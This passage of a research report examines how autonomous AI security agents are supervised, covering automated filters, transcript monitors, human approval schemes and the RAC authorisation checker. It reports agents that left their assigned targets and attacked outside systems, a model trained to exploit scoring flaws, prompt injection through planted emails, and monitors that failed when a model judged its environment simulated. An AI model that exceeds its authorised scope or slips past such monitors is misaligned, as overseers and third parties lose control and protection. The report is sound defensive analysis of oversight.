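Older safeguards did less well on the same transcripts. Claude Code's filter, which checks actions before they run, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. Anthropic suspects that the internal model's attack looked too much like an ordinary security challenge. After three consecutive denials, the filter prompts the user for a decision, so it also depends on human approval.

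Another monitor reviews transcripts afterwards. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of them. By contrast, it caught the internal model's incident only because that model had written about the harm it caused. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would probably catch more than either version alone.

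Training also had a measurable effect on biased reasoning. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5 and trained one to accept that some tasks were impossible. It released the other, partly because employees found it more usable, and now considers this a mistake. In a later comparison, it started from the same partly trained model and gave one copy more of this training. That copy averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The measure covers how a model justifies its actions, so it doesn't show how many real boundary violations the training would have prevented.

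OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists stricter network access, better-confined execution, regular security testing, more monitoring and a centralised incident response process. CyberScoop reports that staff will now receive an alert within 30 minutes of a problem. Faster alerts would not have been enough in June, when staff received a warning but let the evaluation continue, so clear rules for stopping a run also matter. OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August after introducing new safety and security requirements, but the restart doesn't show that they would contain a determined agent. OpenAI's results for Astra concern the model's behaviour, not the strength of the network controls.

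Anthropic's simulation of the Hugging Face attack offers some evidence that training affects whether agents attack. The task had no honest solution, and a message board contained notes from other agents on how to carry out the attack. None of the eight production models attacked the simulated site, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in scoring did so in 38% of runs. The impossible task and the message board were therefore not enough to cause the attack in the production models, although the simulation was much simpler than the original evaluation and had no live agents urging one another on.

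## Asking a person to approve actions

Few researchers who build security agents give a person the power to approve actions. In Nie and colleagues' survey of 100 papers, 95% include a fully autonomous workflow. Only 5% put a human "in the loop", meaning that the agent needs a person's input at particular points, and 8% put a human "on the loop", meaning that a person supervises the agent and may approve high-level outcomes. The categories overlap because one paper can describe several ways of working. The original PentestGPT, for example, counts as in the loop, on the loop and collaborative.

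Fewer than 5% of the papers have a person approve actions before execution, because the 5% also includes papers where a person runs the agent's commands or answers its questions. By a separate count, a person makes key decisions when the agent is uncertain in 4% of the papers and reviews the findings in 12%. The 95% figure for autonomous workflows is less certain than these two, because it comes from a table, while the survey's text lists only 44 such papers.

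Most of these agents ran on test systems, where little needed approval. On a live network, an operator has to decide which actions need approval and whether anyone will have time to judge them.

### Four ways to approve

A person can approve every action, approve only certain types of action, approve a plan once, or review the record afterwards. These all differ from the help that tripled the success rate in AutoPenBench, where a person supplied the plan.

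Having a person approve every action is the slowest option. It also makes it hard for that person to notice the agent gradually going out of scope, because each step may look reasonable on its own.

Approving actions by class requires a way to classify each action before it runs. This is fairly easy with typed tools. It is harder in a raw shell, where a single line can read a file, change it and send it somewhere.

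Approving a plan takes one decision and lets the person judge the overall direction, but a plan rarely specifies every command, and agents change their plans. In several of the 2026 incidents, the agent left its assigned target only after the intended approach had failed, so a plan approved at the start would probably not have covered what the agent did next.

A person who reviews the record after the agent has acted is too late to prevent mistakes, but can reverse some of them and decide how much freedom to give the agent next time.

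### Approval by class of action

One scheme for approval by class comes from practitioner advice to security leaders, so it reflects experience and not experiments. It sets the agent's independence separately for each class of action, using five levels:

- Level 0, manual: a person does the work.
- Level 1, advisory: the agent drafts and a person acts.
- Level 2, supervised: the agent acts after approval.
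- Level 3, conditional: the agent acts within set limits and a person handles exceptions.
- Level 4, independent: the agent acts and a person audits.

The table applies the scheme's five classes to an agent that handles reports of phishing emails. The levels are only an example.

| Class | What it covers | Example | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Querying data | Search mailboxes for copies of the email | 4 |
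| Write | Changes the agent can undo | Disable an account | 3, ordinary staff only |
| Send | Messages outside the team | Warn the recipients | 2 |
| Spend | Money, credits or quota | Pay for a malware analysis | 3, up to a daily limit |
| Delete | Removing what only a backup could restore | Erase every copy of the email | 2 |

The operator can often replace a risky action with a safer one. If the agent quarantines the emails, a person can restore them, so the action belongs in the "write" class and needs less supervision. The same advice recommends approval for costly or hard-to-undo actions whenever the agent reads untrusted material. A phishing email is untrusted by definition, and in OpenSec, instructions planted in emails and logs influenced some of the agents' actions.

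Under the scheme, each action that needs approval should also have a named approver, a deputy and someone who can undo a mistake. A second person should recheck a sample of approvals, and the agent's permission to act on its own should expire unless someone renews it.

These classes suit defensive work better than penetration testing. A port scan only reads information, but it also contacts a machine, which may be fragile or belong to someone else. An exploit can crash a service, and the agent can't undo the outage. A penetration test therefore needs a list of authorised targets as well as these classes. Even in defence, an action classed as "can undo" can have lasting effects, since re-enabling an account doesn't restore the working hours its owner lost.

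### The reviewer's workload

Approving every action would keep a reviewer busy for the whole test. In a test of 234 model calls over 186 minutes, about the length of a PentestGPT v2 run on the GOAD network, the reviewer would have to make a decision about every 48 seconds if every call led to an action that needed approval. The number of actions could be lower, since some calls may only plan or interpret results. Waiting for approval would also lengthen the test, by nearly two hours if each of the 234 decisions took 30 seconds.

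Suppose 2% of the 234 actions are unsafe and the reviewer catches 80% of the unsafe ones. Neither figure is measured. A run would then contain about 4.7 unsafe actions on average, and the reviewer would approve about 0.9 of them. If the actions are independent, the reviewer would approve at least one unsafe action in about 61% of runs.

Now suppose the reviewer sees only irreversible actions. Assume that these make up 5% of all actions and include half of the unsafe ones, and that the reviewer still catches 80% of the unsafe actions they see:

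| What needs approval | Decisions per run | Irreversible unsafe actions that pass | Reversible unsafe actions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 234 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Irreversible actions only | 12 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

The reviewer makes 95% fewer decisions and lets through the same number of irreversible mistakes, but 2.3 reversible unsafe actions run without approval. That may be a good trade, but only if someone later notices and reverses them.

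The workload depends on how common irreversible actions are. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that they make up 0.8% of the tool calls made through its public API, which would mean about two decisions in a run of this length. But the estimate came from Anthropic's own model, and nearly half the calls were for software engineering. The share could easily be higher in a penetration test.

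### Whether people notice dangerous commands

The 80% catch rate seems optimistic given the available evidence, which comes mainly from coding. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 2% of commands were unsafe and users refused exactly those, they would still approve 98%.

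An experiment in the same article is more informative. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. (The dangerous command never ran.)

The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits habituation, in which people stop paying attention to a prompt they have seen many times. But the article doesn't report whether the vendor varied the timing at random, so testers who had seen more prompts may also have differed in other ways, such as working faster.

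Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Asking for approval less often might help only a little unless the prompts also make the danger clearer. The testers had little to lose in an environment set up for the study, and people might be more careful with their own systems.

A reviewer who catches 13.6% of unsafe actions and sees all 234 actions in the GOAD example would let through about 4.0 of the 4.7 unsafe ones, including two irreversible ones. Under the same assumptions, asking the reviewer only about irreversible actions would let fewer unsafe actions through overall if it more than doubled the catch rate. The study didn't test whether asking less often raises the catch rate that much.

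Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan gives them more to disagree with than a single action does, and they may reject it because they prefer another approach, so this figure isn't evidence that they would notice an unsafe step.

Many users also avoid approval decisions. According to Anthropic, 62% have bypassed permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off.

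People grant standing permission outside coding too. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* describes a study in which participants decided what personal data a simulated assistant could use. About 95% granted automatic sharing at least once, and about 90% shared information that a task didn't need. They were more careful when the stakes were higher, with 56% choosing automatic sharing for entertainment and 22% for finance. Security staff might be similarly cautious about a production server, but the study didn't include such decisions.

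### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual actions but interrupt the agent more often. In the February study, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. New users interrupted 5% of turns (a turn is the agent's work between starting and stopping), while experienced users interrupted about 9%.

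Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approval to active monitoring, and argues against rules that would require people to approve every action. The data only partly supports that interpretation. People most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A higher interruption rate therefore doesn't show that people are catching dangerous actions more often. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more corrections.

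Interrupting an agent works best when the damage takes time to occur. A tester can stop a long password-guessing attack after the first few attempts, but can't recall a message the agent has already sent. The students who watched ARTEMIS on Stanford's network could end a session but did not approve each command beforehand, so they had the same limitation.

The agent can also stop and ask for clarification. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions might direct a person's attention to the right moments, but Anthropic cautions that some may be unnecessary or come at the wrong moments. An agent may also fail to ask if it mistakes a real environment for a simulation.

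### Using a model as the reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with an automated filter. The filter blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers, including 800 that the testers had approved. It allowed only six that the testers had refused.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the filter doesn't check actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, or edits inside the user's project, which are easy to reverse. A language model checks all other actions. It is given the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

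An earlier version of the filter wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone further than the user wanted. With so few examples, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the filter had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

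Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

These results come from the company that sells the filter. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant prompts don't lead to safe behaviour, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still passed and asks for more independent confirmation. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which makes sense only if they read the commands more carefully than most of the testers did.

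### Why coding results may not carry over to security work

Anthropic warns that its findings on Claude Code may not generalise to other fields. Programmers can usually test and review an agent's work before releasing it. A penetration test acts on the target immediately, so a reviewer often has no later chance to catch a mistake.

Unsafe actions are also harder to recognise in a penetration test than in coding. In coding, a command that searches for passwords or attacks a server is suspicious in itself, and auto mode's default rules block an agent from searching credential stores for usable logins. Authorised testers routinely search for passwords and attack servers. The same command can be authorised on one host and illegal on another, so a reviewer has to check the target as well as the technique. The filter performed much worse on the transcripts of the 2026 incidents, which suggests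 that its 89% result doesn't apply to penetration tests.

Professional testers might do better than the paid coders because they know what the commands do, or worse because commands that look dangerous are normal in their work. The person who could refuse commands in Henke's AutoPentest rarely did, but no dangerous commands were planted, so the result doesn't show how many a tester would catch. Repeating the 1,053-person experiment with penetration testers and out-of-scope targets would measure this.

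### Checking authorisation outside the model

For some decisions, a program can replace a reviewer's judgement by comparing the action with a record of what the operator authorised. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested one such program, RAC, in *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows*. RAC sits between the agent and its tools, which communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools.

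RAC is meant to stop "authorization drift", in which an agent exceeds its task through a series of individually permitted steps. In one example, a user asks an assistant to find free times in a calendar, without reading related messages or contacting anyone. The assistant reads the calendar, searches the user's email for context and sends someone a message to reschedule. It has standing access to all three tools, so ordinary access controls allow every step.

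RAC begins with a grant, a structured record of what the user has authorised for the session. Before each tool call, it checks three things:

- The user, action, resource and purpose are all within the authority that remains.
- The resource appears in the grant or in the verified output of an earlier accepted step.
- Limits on delegation still hold, as do conditions such as time or environment.

RAC takes this information from trusted records and ignores the model's explanation for the action. An accepted step can narrow the remaining authority but never widen it. If RAC blocks a step, that step can't justify later ones.

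Suppose a client authorises tests on 12 servers, and the agent finds a password on one of them that also works for an outside cloud account. The login tool would accept the password, but RAC would block the call because the account isn't in the grant, whatever the agent's reason.

Zhang and colleagues compared RAC with simpler checks on two sets of workflows. The strongest alternative combined a list of permitted tools with a record of the resources used so far.

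| Test | RAC | Strongest alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Violations missed in constructed workflows | 0 of 1,008 | 509 of 1,008 |
| Violations blocked in workflows planned by a language model | 207 of 223 (92.8%) | 163 of 237 (68.8%) |

(The totals in the second row differ because they include only the violations that each version reached.)

The zero is mainly evidence that the program follows its own rules, because the researchers built those workflows around the kinds of violation that RAC's rules cover. The second test is fairer, because the model that wrote the plans was given no information about RAC. But the researchers left out ambiguous cases, which a person would also struggle with.

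In a third test, RAC controlled access to a real file server. It stopped nine of 29 planned steps before they reached the server and allowed the other 20. All 29 decisions were correct. Without RAC, the same plans caused five unsafe changes to files.

In the prototype, 99% of the checks took less than 0.4 milliseconds, so checking 234 actions would add less than a tenth of a second. RAC also avoids the fatigue of human approval, but it can enforce only what the grant and its configuration express.

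### Actions that bypass the check

RAC protects only against actions that pass through it. An agent that can start programs or open network connections directly can bypass it, and a permitted tool can have hidden side effects. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend routing file, program and network access through the same control point or restricting that access on the host.

An approval check is especially hard to apply to a raw shell, because the check might receive only a request to run a command. This is a reason to use typed tools even if they don't improve the agent's success rate.

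RAC also assumes that the grant is correct. If the client lists the wrong address range, RAC will allow attacks on the wrong machines. The prototype would probably also block some legitimate penetration testing, because it rejects any step that relies on the verified outputs of two earlier steps. Logging in to one server with a password from another could be such a step. The researchers didn't test RAC on security work, so it isn't known how often this would happen.

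A person could handle these exceptions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the record of a violation could trigger a request for human approval. The reviewer would see far fewer prompts, each with a specific reason, such as a host that isn't on the list. Neither RAC nor the agent can reliably work out on its own who owns the host, but the reviewer could ask the client.

Organisations seem to be requiring human approval for fewer AI actions. In a survey by the security vendor Illumio, reported in Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, 70% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Only 49% said they could audit every action an agent takes, so many organisations would also struggle to review those actions afterwards.

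About a quarter of respondents named a written definition of what the agent may do as one of their two main controls, making it the least common choice. Illumio has an interest in this result because it sells products that restrict access between systems. The survey also measured what people reported, not whether the controls worked. An Illumio executive told Help Net Security that organisations find it hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do. For a penetration test, much of that work should already be done, because the client and the testers agree on a list of targets before they start.
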